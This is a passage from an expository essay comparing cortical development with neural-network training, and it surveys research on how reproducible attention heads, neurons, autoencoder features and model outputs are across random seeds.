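Jeff Hawkins popularized the idea in AI with his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, which credits Mountcastle with the idea of a common "algorithm". The word was Hawkins's, and Mountcastle was later more cautious. *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997) allows that modules in different large regions may differ in cell types, connections and even mode of processing.

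Douglas and Martin (2004) found the same basic arrangement of excitatory neurons in every cortical area where anyone had looked for it. Areas with similar wiring can still compute different things, because the strengths of the connections also matter. Similarly, two layers of a transformer have identical wiring but do different things after training.

The rewired ferrets are the usual evidence for a common algorithm, but the 2020 essay *How uniform is the neocortex?* describes another possible explanation. Young cortex could resemble a stem cell, with an inherited program for each kind of input, and visual signals would trigger the vision program wherever they arrived. The reading area is harder to explain this way, since evolution can't have supplied a program for written words.

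### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues that the brain starts with a prior (built-in assumptions, mostly in its architecture), a simple utility function that determines what counts as good, and a learning algorithm. It learns nearly everything else from data. Cannell contrasts this with evolved modularity, the view of many evolutionary psychologists that the mind is a collection of inborn programs for particular problems, such as recognizing faces.

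One of his arguments is that the genome is far too small to specify each connection among the about 200 million neurons in human V1, although genes can build a large area by repeating a simple pattern. He concludes that "the data is what matters", and that controlling an AI's training is the most direct way to control the result.

Cannell concedes that the stable layout of the cortex across people seems to favor evolved modularity, but he considers the evidence from ferrets and from blind people who navigate by echoes decisive against it. The ferret evidence isn't decisive, because A1 resembles V1 to begin with and nobody has shown that its cell types changed. The stable layout isn't decisive either, since shared input could also produce it.

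### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, chiefly the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. A part of the brain learns from scratch, in his sense, if its output starts out no more useful to the animal than chance and becomes useful only through learning during the animal's life. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, a "steering subsystem" that works from birth and supplies reflexes and rewards.

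This leaves a great deal to the genes, which specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns at each age. Byrnes would accept 50,000 different learning rules in different parts of the cortex, although he thinks the parts are mostly alike. His view is therefore compatible with the early gradients and regions in the embryo, but a cortical face detector that worked before any experience of faces would contradict it.

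Byrnes argues that some circuits seem to mix their inputs at random on a small scale, so the neurons that receive the mixture have to learn which combinations are useful. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion granule cells of this kind, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly list their connections. Byrnes also thinks that the brainstem controls most of what newborns do. He admits that this is hard to test, because a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds of experience and learning may begin in the womb.

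In the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone cites a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain in which a disproportionate share of the cell types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if the most specific genetic instructions were for these regions, but the number of cell types is only a rough measure of how much is inborn.

Byrnes also considers how genes could specify a reaction to "a friend". They can't tie the reaction to particular neurons, because which neurons will represent friends isn't fixed in advance. He proposes that some circuits learn to predict innate reactions, such as laughing or fleeing, from activity in the learned parts of the brain. Each brain would then have to locate its own concepts, much as a safety researcher has to train a new detector for each new model.

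### Differences between areas, and knowledge in the wiring

In *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, Marcus (2014) argued against the idea of a single cortical circuit. He said that forty years of searching had not identified one and that the brain may have 700 or 800 types of neuron. He suggested that the cortex consists of configurable blocks that evolved by duplication and then diverged, so they are configured differently in different areas. This resembles the serial homology model and fits the evidence on cortical areas better than strict uniformity does.

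He also argued that layered networks of uniform design were "nowhere" in understanding natural language. The success of large language models has since proved him wrong, and it shows that one design can learn both language and vision. It does not show whether the cortex learns them in a similar way.

Byrnes's distinction between architecture and learned knowledge raises a different difficulty, because wiring rules can contain knowledge. Barabási and Beynon (2021), in *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors*, gave each artificial neuron a set of gene levels *X* and used a table *O* to specify how strongly each pair of genes connects two neurons. The weight between neurons *i* and *j* is the sum over all pairs of genes *a* and *b*:

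*W*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *X*(*i*, *a*) · *O*(*a*, *b*) · *X*(*j*, *b*)

Suppose neuron *i* has only gene 1, at level 2, and neuron *j* has only gene 2, at level 3. If the table entry for genes 1 and 2 is 0.1, the weight is 2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

Barabási and Beynon adjusted the gene levels and the table, but never the weights directly, until the resulting networks could recognize handwritten digits "at birth". In one version, a neuron's gene levels depended on its position, as they do in an embryo with patterning signals. This version used fewer than 700 adjustable numbers to generate a network of about 620,000 weights, which identified digits correctly more than 90 percent of the time.

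A short set of developmental rules can therefore contain knowledge of a task. But the experimenters had to find those rules by training on digits, so the learning took place in the part of the experiment that represents evolution. Some neuroscientists believe that such "evolutionary pretraining" also shaped the cortex, but Byrnes rejects this. Researchers can easily separate an artificial network's starting state from what early experience adds by saving the weights before the first training example, which is very hard to do in animals.

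### Matching the factors

The factors that developmental neuroscientists vary have rough counterparts in AI:

| In the cortex | In a neural network |
|---|---|
| Genome | Architecture, training objective, learning rule and the scheme for choosing starting weights |
| Individuals of one species | Training runs with different random seeds |
| Species | Model designs |
| Routes from the thalamus | Places where each kind of data enters |
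| Spontaneous activity before birth | Artificial data that the developer generates for early training |
| Experience | Training data |

Differences between individuals are an imperfect match for differences between random seeds, because individuals also differ in their genes and experiences. Genetically identical animals raised alike would be a closer match. Byrnes cites evidence that even genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a brain region involved in learning, which is the kind of variation that a random seed produces.

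Most large language models are transformers, so a structure that recurs across them could come from what their designs have in common. Biologists have the same difficulty explaining pinwheels in cats and monkeys, which share ancestors.

The routes from the thalamus to the cortex have the weakest counterpart in a neural network. In a text-only transformer, all data enters at the first layer and passes through every later one, so the model has no neighboring areas that could have received different inputs. A model with a separate network for images is more like the cortex in this respect.

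Experience also differs, because animals choose where to look. The monkeys raised without faces later looked more at hands, which affected what they could learn next. A language model that learns to predict text from a fixed collection does not influence its data, though a model that learns by acting does.

### Where the comparison fails

Evolution has favored brains that develop reliably. The FGF8 gradient in mouse embryos, for example, seems to stretch as the tissue grows. Developers, by contrast, select models for their performance, which does not depend on whether the same internal parts appear each time a model is trained.

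Long axons in the cortex take up space, use energy and delay signals, so it is more efficient for neurons that work together to lie close together. This helps explain why the cortex has maps. In an ordinary layer of an artificial network, reordering the neurons along with their connections doesn't change the output, so ten neurons have 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 equivalent orders. The regular placement of cortical areas is therefore no reason to expect regular placement within a layer.

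Developers can also start a new model from the weights of an old one, whereas no animal inherits its parents' synapses. If the new model has the same internal structures as the old one, it's important to know whether it developed them again or kept them.

### Text-trained networks given images

Researchers can test how general a network's learned processing is by starting from already trained weights. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention heads and blocks of neurons in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They trained only the input and output layers and a few small adjustments, about 0.086 percent of the weights in one image task. The inputs were bits, arithmetic expressions, images or protein sequences.

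The frozen network seemed to do about as well as networks trained entirely on each task. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it scored 72.1 percent, while a fully trained network scored 70.3 percent. The comparison was uneven because the frozen network had 36 layers and the fully trained one had 3.

There was also a problem with the learning rate, the size of each training step. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, found that the rate Lu's team had used was almost high enough to make full training fail. When they chose the best rate for each network, the order reversed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for networks of 12 layers:

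| Trainable part | Starting weights | Lists of operations | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small part | Random | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Small part | From text | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Everything | Random | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Everything | From text | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Training on text helped the frozen networks on every task, so some of what GPT-2 learned is useful beyond text. But full training did much better than freezing on three of the four tasks, and when all the weights could change, starting from the text-trained weights made a large difference on only one task.

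These experiments are only a loose parallel to the ferret experiments. The ferrets' A1 received visual signals before it had learned much about sound, so an untrained network that receives images would be a closer match. A frozen language model is more like an adult auditory cortex that has to process images without changing its connections.

Later work also reused pretrained weights but usually trained more of the network. *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers* (2023) put a single frozen block from a language model into an otherwise trainable image network. In *Better Together* (2025), an image transformer that started from the weights of BERT, an older text model, did better than one that started from random weights.

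Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, found the same with a small Llama model. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, starting from text-pretrained weights instead of random ones raised Llama's accuracy from 49.3 to 64.7 percent, but GPT-2's only from 58.0 to 60.4 percent. Llama did worse than GPT-2 from random weights despite being larger, so part of its gain may have come from avoiding a poor training run.

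Another result from Luo and Shen supports this explanation. When they gave every CIFAR-10 picture a random label, GPT-2 with weights from text training memorized 93.9 percent of the labels, while GPT-2 with random weights memorized 34.2 percent. Since random labels contain nothing to understand, text training must make the network easier to train, whatever else it contributes.

Developers now often train one model on text and images together, but the two kinds of data don't help each other equally. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports that added text improved image generation, while visual data hardly affected language. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), adding up to 200 billion tokens (small pieces of data) of text to a fixed 50 billion tokens of visual data improved both image generation and image understanding. Learning to generate images had little effect on the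 model's other abilities. A shared learning process can't explain this asymmetry by itself, so the kind of data must matter too.

### Early deprivation in networks

A critical period is a time in early life when a lack of normal input does lasting damage. Neuroscientists usually attribute it to biochemical changes that make the brain less plastic with age. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) found a similar effect in artificial networks, which have no such biochemistry.

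Researchers simulated a cataract in a neural network by shrinking CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again, which removed the fine detail. After a period of training on these blurred pictures, they trained the network on sharp ones for another 160 epochs, or passes through the data. If the blur had lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times the normal level. Blur that began late in training did little or no harm.

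The damage depended on the kind of deprivation. Turning the pictures upside down early in training did no lasting damage, presumably because the network could still learn edges and textures from them. Replacing the pictures with random noise was less harmful than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about images from noise, but blurred pictures train it to treat images as having no fine detail.

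To find out what had changed inside the networks, the researchers measured the Fisher information of the weights, which is high when a small change to a weight greatly alters the output. In normal training, it rose early and then fell, and it was highest in the middle layers. In networks trained on blurred pictures, it was highest in the top layer. If the networks were switched to sharp pictures early enough, it became highest in the middle layers again, but after a long period of blur, the switch hardly changed its distribution across the layers.

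The effect also appeared when the learning rate stayed constant, so smaller training steps do not explain the networks' loss of flexibility. Depth matters more. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically, and the damage increased with the number of layers. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), which imitated a lazy eye by blurring the input to one of two pathways, also found that critical periods depended on depth.

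*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) argues that a network may learn more robust features if its vision starts blurred and gradually sharpens, as a baby's does.

There is a similar dispute about language. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) contrasts the view that genes reduce plasticity on a schedule with the view that learning a language reduces it. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested the second view with speech recognition models that imitated children adopted abroad. One group of models learned German, then abruptly switched to French.

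Within 4,000 training steps, these models' accuracy in German fell to 25.9 percent, about what they scored when the audio was shuffled. In French they eventually matched models trained only on French. But in the lowest four of the twelve layers, their responses to German speech remained more like those of models trained on German than one would expect from French training alone. The upper eight layers retained almost no trace of German.

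The traces helped models relearn their first language. Across the languages tested, they did so 14 percent faster than models never trained on it, and replacing their earliest layers with those of a model without this training removed much or all of the advantage. Plantinga and colleagues think that low layers resist change because all the layers above depend on them. Their models show that learning alone can produce such an effect, but a biochemical schedule may also play a part in the brain.

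### Predictions for AI models

Models should be most alike in the information they contain. Two models that differ only in their random seeds should both contain the information that is common in their data and useful for the task, and a simple program that reads their internal activity should recover it from either. They should agree less reliably on rare facts, because learning from a few examples depends more on chance. This prediction would be wrong if one of two equally capable models often lacked common information that the other had.

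If Cannell's claim about data is right, changing a network's training data should alter what it learns more than changing its design does. Even then, removing a subject from the data should weaken the neurons dedicated to that subject more than related abilities, as it did in the image network trained without faces.

The orientation maps suggest that the overall statistics of a network's organization should recur across training runs more reliably than its individual parts. The share of neurons that respond to a given kind of thing should be similar across random seeds, but many neurons should have no exact counterpart in another run. Exact counterparts are more likely where the network's design provides a separate part for a job or where one solution is much easier to learn than the others.

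Neurons that respond to the same feature in independent training runs should have the same position within a layer no more often than chance. If they match more often, the runs probably shared some of their starting weights. A feature's depth should be more consistent between runs, because a feature built from simpler features has to come after them. In a model with twice as many layers, the same features should appear in roughly the same order, spread over more layers.

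The order of the training data should matter most in the layers nearest the input. If two models train on different data first and then on the same data for a long time, their lowest layers should differ more than their upper ones, as they did in the speech models. A language model might not follow this pattern, because its input is already divided into words and word pieces, while a speech model has to learn the sounds first.

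## Language models retrained from different random seeds

Retraining a model with only the random seed changed is the simplest test of which internal structures reappear. Researchers first have to find a structure in the new run, and they can't rely on its old position to locate it. Suppose a tiny network has one input, one output and two neurons that pass on positive numbers unchanged. The first neuron multiplies the input by 2 and the second by 0.5. The output adds 3 times the first result to 10 times the second. For an input of 4, the output is 3 × 8 + 10 × 2 = 44.

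A second run might learn the same two neurons in the opposite order. Its output would be 10 × 2 + 3 × 8, which is also 44, but each of its four weights would differ from the weight in the same position in the first run.

### How to compare two runs

Researchers usually compare two runs by matching each part of one with the most similar part of the other. Suppose neurons A and B are in one run, and C and D are in the other. A has a similarity of 0.9 to C and 0.8 to D, while B has 0.85 to C and 0.1 to D. If each neuron gets its best match, A and B are both matched with C, and the average similarity is 0.875. If A and B must have different matches, the best arrangement is A with D and B with C, and the average is 0.825.

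Both methods match every neuron to a partner, even neurons with no real counterpart. The best of several thousand candidates can also look fairly similar by chance, so a matching score means little without a baseline for unrelated neurons.

Rotating the directions in the residual stream, like reordering them, can leave a model's output the same. One run might represent plural nouns along the direction (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). If the second run's layers also read and write in rotated directions, the two models behave identically. A method called Procrustes alignment finds the single rotation that brings one run's activity closest to the other's. For a stream of 512 numbers, a rotation has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 adjustable angles. With so many angles, the rotation can fit coincidences, which researchers can detect by testing it on new text.

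Similarity scores avoid alignment altogether by comparing each run's table of similarities between inputs, much as O'Doherty and colleagues did with infants and adults. The most common score of this kind is centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

*CKA* = Σ *K*(*i*, *j*) · *L*(*i*, *j*) / √(Σ *K*(*i*, *j*)² · Σ *L*(*i*, *j*)²)

Here *K* and *L* are the two tables with their averages removed. A score of 1 means that the tables have the same pattern. Reordering or rotating the activity doesn't change the score. But a few strong contrasts, such as between words and punctuation, can produce a high score even if the runs differ on something rare that a safety monitor might depend on.

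### Attention heads in 26 designs

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 small language models to find out whether the same attention heads reappear when a model is retrained from a different random seed. They used 26 configurations. Twenty-four had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without blocks of ordinary neurons, and used one of two training methods. They trained each of these 50 times on 2 billion tokens of web text. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights, and they trained each of those five times on 9 billion tokens.

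For each token in a text, an attention head distributes its attention over that token and the ones before it. This gives a table with the same rows and columns in every run, so no alignment is necessary. The researchers compared two heads by the cosine similarity of their tables, which is 1 if the tables have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common, and averaged the result over 100 prompts. They then looked for a head's best match in the same layer of every other run:

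*stability of a head* = average over the other runs of its best match in each

If a head's best matches in three other runs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its stability is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.70. The average does not show that the head has a close counterpart in two runs and none in the third.

Attention heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one 8-layer design, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. When the researchers let a head match heads in any layer, most still matched best at the same depth, though heads from the middle layers often matched one in a neighboring layer. A head's approximate depth is more repeatable than its exact attention pattern.

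The middle-layer heads were also the least like the other heads in their own layer, so some of the stability of the early and late layers may reflect redundancy among their heads. If all eight heads in a layer behave alike, each will have a good match in every run, whether or not it has a counterpart of its own. Designs with 16 heads per layer also had a slightly smaller stability gap than those with 8, as one would expect if a larger pool of candidates makes a good match easier to find.

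Longer prompts lowered the scores, especially in the middle layers. The runs therefore differed more on texts of 50 tokens than on texts of 5, and people use language models on far longer texts.

Bali and colleagues also switched off heads one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. In later layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more than the stable ones. The correlations were small and noisy, but they count against the idea that only unimportant heads vary between seeds.

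### Weight decay and the residual stream

Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head looks, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability across layers was −0.51 in one GPT-2 design and −0.82 in the other. The team therefore tested weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. They compared Adam, a standard training method, with AdamW, which adds weight decay.

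Weight decay made attention heads clearly more stable across seeds in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without ordinary neurons, but hardly changed how well the models predicted text. How much a model's heads vary between seeds therefore depends partly on a training choice that a developer might make for other reasons. Large models are commonly trained with AdamW, which includes weight decay, so the results with plain Adam probably overstate how much heads vary in large models.

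The residual stream was more stable than the heads in every design, even though the heads write into it. Different sets of heads can apparently add up to similar content. The size of the gap is uncertain because the team scored the heads by cosine similarity and the stream by CKA, and equal scores on these two measures don't mean equal stability.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) used CKA to measure which layers within each model resemble one another, and found a very similar pattern across three seeds. But these models began with blocks from an earlier stage of training, and if all three runs started with the same blocks, they had more in common than models trained from scratch.

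### The same jobs in different heads

Some attention heads perform a function simple enough that researchers can look for it directly. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, if "the cat" appeared earlier and the current token is "the", the induction head predicts "cat". It relies on the previous-token head for information about what preceded each token.

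In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with nine runs per size. At 16 points in training, he measured the share of attention each head gave to the preceding token. In every size, strong previous-token heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed them somewhat earlier and faster. A single curve relating the strongest head's attention to training time accounted for 95 percent of the variation across all runs and sizes.

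The positions of these heads varied more than their timing did. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, give the positions for four runs of a very small model, which has two layers of eight heads each and 3 million weights:

| Job | Layer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | First | Heads 1 and 4 | Head 1 | Head 4 | Heads 0 and 3 |
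| Attend to the current token | First | Head 5 | Head 6 | Head 2 | Head 6 |
| Induction | Second | Heads 6 and 7 | Head 0 | Head 6 | Heads 1 and 3 |

The same jobs appeared in the same layers in all four runs, but the number of heads doing each job varied. Across all pairs of runs, heads with the same job had the same index within their layer four times, which is also the average expected from random numbering. This agrees with the prediction that placement within a layer should match no more often than chance.

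Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in the model's overall organization. For each token in a text, they estimated whether each head helps or hinders the model's prediction of that token. Each token therefore had a profile of 16 numbers. They then plotted tokens with similar profiles close together, as biologists do with cells that have similar gene activity.

The resulting pictures looked much alike in all four runs. Tokens that ended a word, tokens that continued a repeated phrase and numerals each occupied about the same region. Spaces that followed other spaces formed a protruding group in all four, which suggests that the model counts them. This group developed differently across runs, separating from the main body of tokens during training only in runs 1 and 2. The researchers conclude that which head does what depends on chance, while the larger organization largely follows from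 the design and the data. Their drawing method can distort distances, so the broad regions are more reliable than the exact shapes.

### Neurons with a counterpart

Most individual neurons have no close counterpart in another training run. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, recorded neuron activity in five GPT-2 small models on 5 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation between its activity and that of any neuron in another model. They then subtracted a baseline, the highest correlation they could get after randomly mixing the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

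Late in training, 5.7 percent of neurons met this standard, up from 4.7 percent at an earlier checkpoint. The share was 11.3 percent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4 percent with a threshold of 0.6. These are averages over comparisons between two models, so the share with counterparts in all five can be no larger. More than 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and in the last two layers over 90 percent were. The middle layers were less stable, as with attention heads.

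Switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than switching off other neurons did. Nandan and colleagues describe these other neurons both as a control and as all the remaining neurons. If they were all the remaining neurons, the result is surprising, because a model would have lost about 94 percent of its ordinary neurons with little effect. The safer conclusion is that the few neurons that recur affect predictions more than their number would suggest.

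### When the tool has its own random seed

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers study features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's activity that ideally stands for one thing, such as legal citations. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes the model's activity *h* as a sum of a few directions *e* from a long list:

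*h* ≈ *z*₁*e*₁ + *z*₂*e*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*e*ₙ, with almost every *z* equal to zero

The autoencoder's training also starts from a random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only that seed and kept the language model and data fixed. When they trained two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features in one also appeared in the other. Because both used the same language model, we can't tell from this figure whether a retrained Llama would differ.

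When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on a small Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features in each were absent from the other eight, so a single autoencoder misses many features that another would find. Many features that appeared in only one autoencoder still made sense to human readers, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

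The share of features that recurs across training runs depends heavily on how many features the autoencoder has. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder with only 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into types. They trained it five times, and the features nearly always recurred.

| Language model | Features in the autoencoder | Share that recurs under another seed |
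|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 15 | 93.3% |

The models and their inputs also differ, so we can't attribute the whole difference in overlap to the length of the list. But Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap when they lengthened the list for one model.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined the features that fail to recur. They trained 96 autoencoders on the seventh layer of one GPT-2 model. About 52 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other autoencoders, while about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable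 features as stable ones.

Although the unstable features did not recur individually, they lay in much the same part of the space of possible activity each time. The autoencoders seem to have described that part using different axes, much as a surveyor can locate any point in a field by its distance north and east of a post, or by its distance northeast and northwest. In an artificial test where some of the true features lay in the same plane, the autoencoders found the plane but divided it differently under different seeds.

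The researchers also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 model with random weights. Few of the resulting features recurred, yet an automatic system produced explanations for them that scored well. A convincing description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is real, and recurrence is a useful additional check.

To measure how much two language models differ, researchers would need to train several autoencoders on each. If 40 percent of features match between the models, and 42 percent match between two autoencoders trained on the same model, nearly all of the apparent difference between the models comes from the autoencoders.

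### Matching features after a rotation

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that independently trained models compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a random rotation. The main test took nine runs of a Pythia model with 70 million weights, trained an autoencoder on one run, and applied it to the others. In most layers, the autoencoder reconstructed their activity worse than guessing the average would have. After a single rotation of each run's activity, it accounted for 85 to 99 percent of the variation. The rotations were about as large as random ones, and a statistical test found no difference between the two.

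This is good evidence that the runs use different directions, but weaker evidence that their features correspond. In a similar experiment on a tiny network trained to match brackets, the rotated activity of other runs scored 97 to 99 percent, but random noise with the same averages and correlations as the original activity scored 94 to 98 percent. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activity well if the activity's strongest directions line up with those of the original, regardless of what the activity represents.

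A more demanding test is whether a feature becomes active on the same words in both runs. In the Pythia models, rotation raised the average correlation from close to zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. Rotation therefore recovers part of the correspondence but leaves much unexplained.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotation. When each run had its own autoencoder, about 98 percent of the feature directions in the middle layers matched before any rotation, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. If the directions were random in a stream of 512 numbers, the best match among some 4,000 candidates would have a similarity of only about 0.2. The directions may have matched because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and kept some of that starting direction. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about a public collection of autoencoders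 that all began from one seed.

In either case, developers can't assume that a direction they use to monitor or steer one model will work in a retrained copy. When McCann took directions that represented sentiment, names or large numbers in one run and added them to models from other runs, they disturbed those models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's.

### One family of algorithms for addition

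In small arithmetic tasks, researchers can work out a network's whole algorithm and state exactly what changes between runs. They often use modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 is 2.

Many networks learn to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. If a number *a* has the angle *wa*, the network can combine the positions of two numbers with a standard identity:

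cos(*wa*) · cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) · sin(*wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))

It then scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest for the right one. Neighboring answers get almost the same score, so the network uses several circles with different values of *w*, called frequencies, and adds up the scores. Only the right answer scores high at every frequency. The frequencies a network uses depend on its seed.

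In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended this analysis in *A Toy Model of Universality* to other operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a set of objects. The networks consistently used one general method, which represents each item to be combined as a table of numbers and multiplies the tables. For most such tasks, several sets of tables would work, and the sets that a network learned, and the order in which it learned them, varied from run to run.

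The general method also has rivals. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, also from 2023, Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas described networks that average the two positions instead of adding the angles. The midpoint between 9 and 5 on a clock face lies in the direction of 7, and twice 7 is 14, or 2. This "pizza" method has a weakness, because the midpoint's distance from the center is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|

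The midpoint between 3 and 9, which are opposite each other, is at the centre of the circle, so it gives no answer. The network has to rely on its other circles, where the two numbers are closer together. Small changes in the design or the starting weights determined whether a network used the clock method, the pizza method or a mixture.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken and colleagues argued that these are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a subset of the numbers, and the network picks the number that all the subsets share. The Chinese remainder theorem is the exact version of this idea. For example, the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 is 8.

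Whether two runs learned the same algorithm therefore depends on how abstractly one describes it. A description that covers every run may be too general for editing or monitoring a particular one. Most of what a language model learns also lacks the compact mathematical structure that limits the possible solutions for addition.

### Outputs that converge, diverge and reconverge

Differences inside models matter less if the outputs agree. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of five Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

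*divergence* = Σ *p*(*token*) · log(*p*(*token*) / *q*(*token*))

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that two runs give to each possible next token. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the first run gives them 80 and 20 percent while the second gives them 50 percent each. The divergence is then 0.8 · log₂(1.6) + 0.2 · log₂(0.4), or about 0.28 bits. It would be zero if the two runs made identical predictions.

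The runs did not simply grow more alike:

| Training steps | Disagreement between runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Very little; all tokens seem about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | To use the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, except in the smallest models | To use the preceding text better |

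Every model's predictions kept improving while the runs moved apart, so each was learning to fit the data in its own way. The final phase began at about the time that induction heads form. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may help stabilize training, but the only evidence is the timing. Larger models reconverged faster, while runs of the smallest models ended training about as different from each other as they had begun.

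The trained models agreed most on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, they disagreed more than untrained models, which give nearly every token the same probability. This fits the prediction that runs should agree less reliably on things that appear only a few times in the training data, although a rare token is not the same as a rare fact.

The Pythia runs come from *PolyPythias* (2025), in which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained each of the five sizes nine more times. The runs had similar accuracy but often chose different answers to multiple-choice questions. At the end of training, agreement between runs was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions where chance agreement is 25 percent, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer 62.5 percent of the time.

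The information inside these models varied much less. The team trained simple programs to read seven properties from each model's activity, including a word's part of speech, its grammatical relations and the topic of the text. The results were consistent across seeds and changed in similar ways during training. This supports the prediction that runs are most alike in common, useful content, though all seven properties are basic ones that any competent language model needs.

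Two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million weights, were exceptions. Their error jumped suddenly during training, and their final accuracy was unusual. Someone who trained only one of these two models would have had little reason to suspect it was atypical.

### Different behavior on unfamiliar cases

Models that do equally well on familiar examples can generalize differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, but they differed in the random initial weights of the new output layer and in the order of the training examples.

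On ordinary test sentences, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. A second test used pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words but do not imply each other. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 percent. Some copies had evidently learned to rely on shared words, which usually works in the training data, and they could not be identified from their scores on the ordinary sentences.

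*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites other BERT experiments in which both the starting weights and the data order contributed to such differences. It also cites evidence that language models keep detectable traces of their training seed.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a larger and more recent comparison, tested whether models with 3 billion weights benefit from training first on artificial bracket sequences. Across three seeds, this early training raised the average score on a range of tasks by 1.7 to 1.9 points. Its effect on a grammar test varied more, from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a researcher who trained with only one seed could have reported either a small harm or a benefit.

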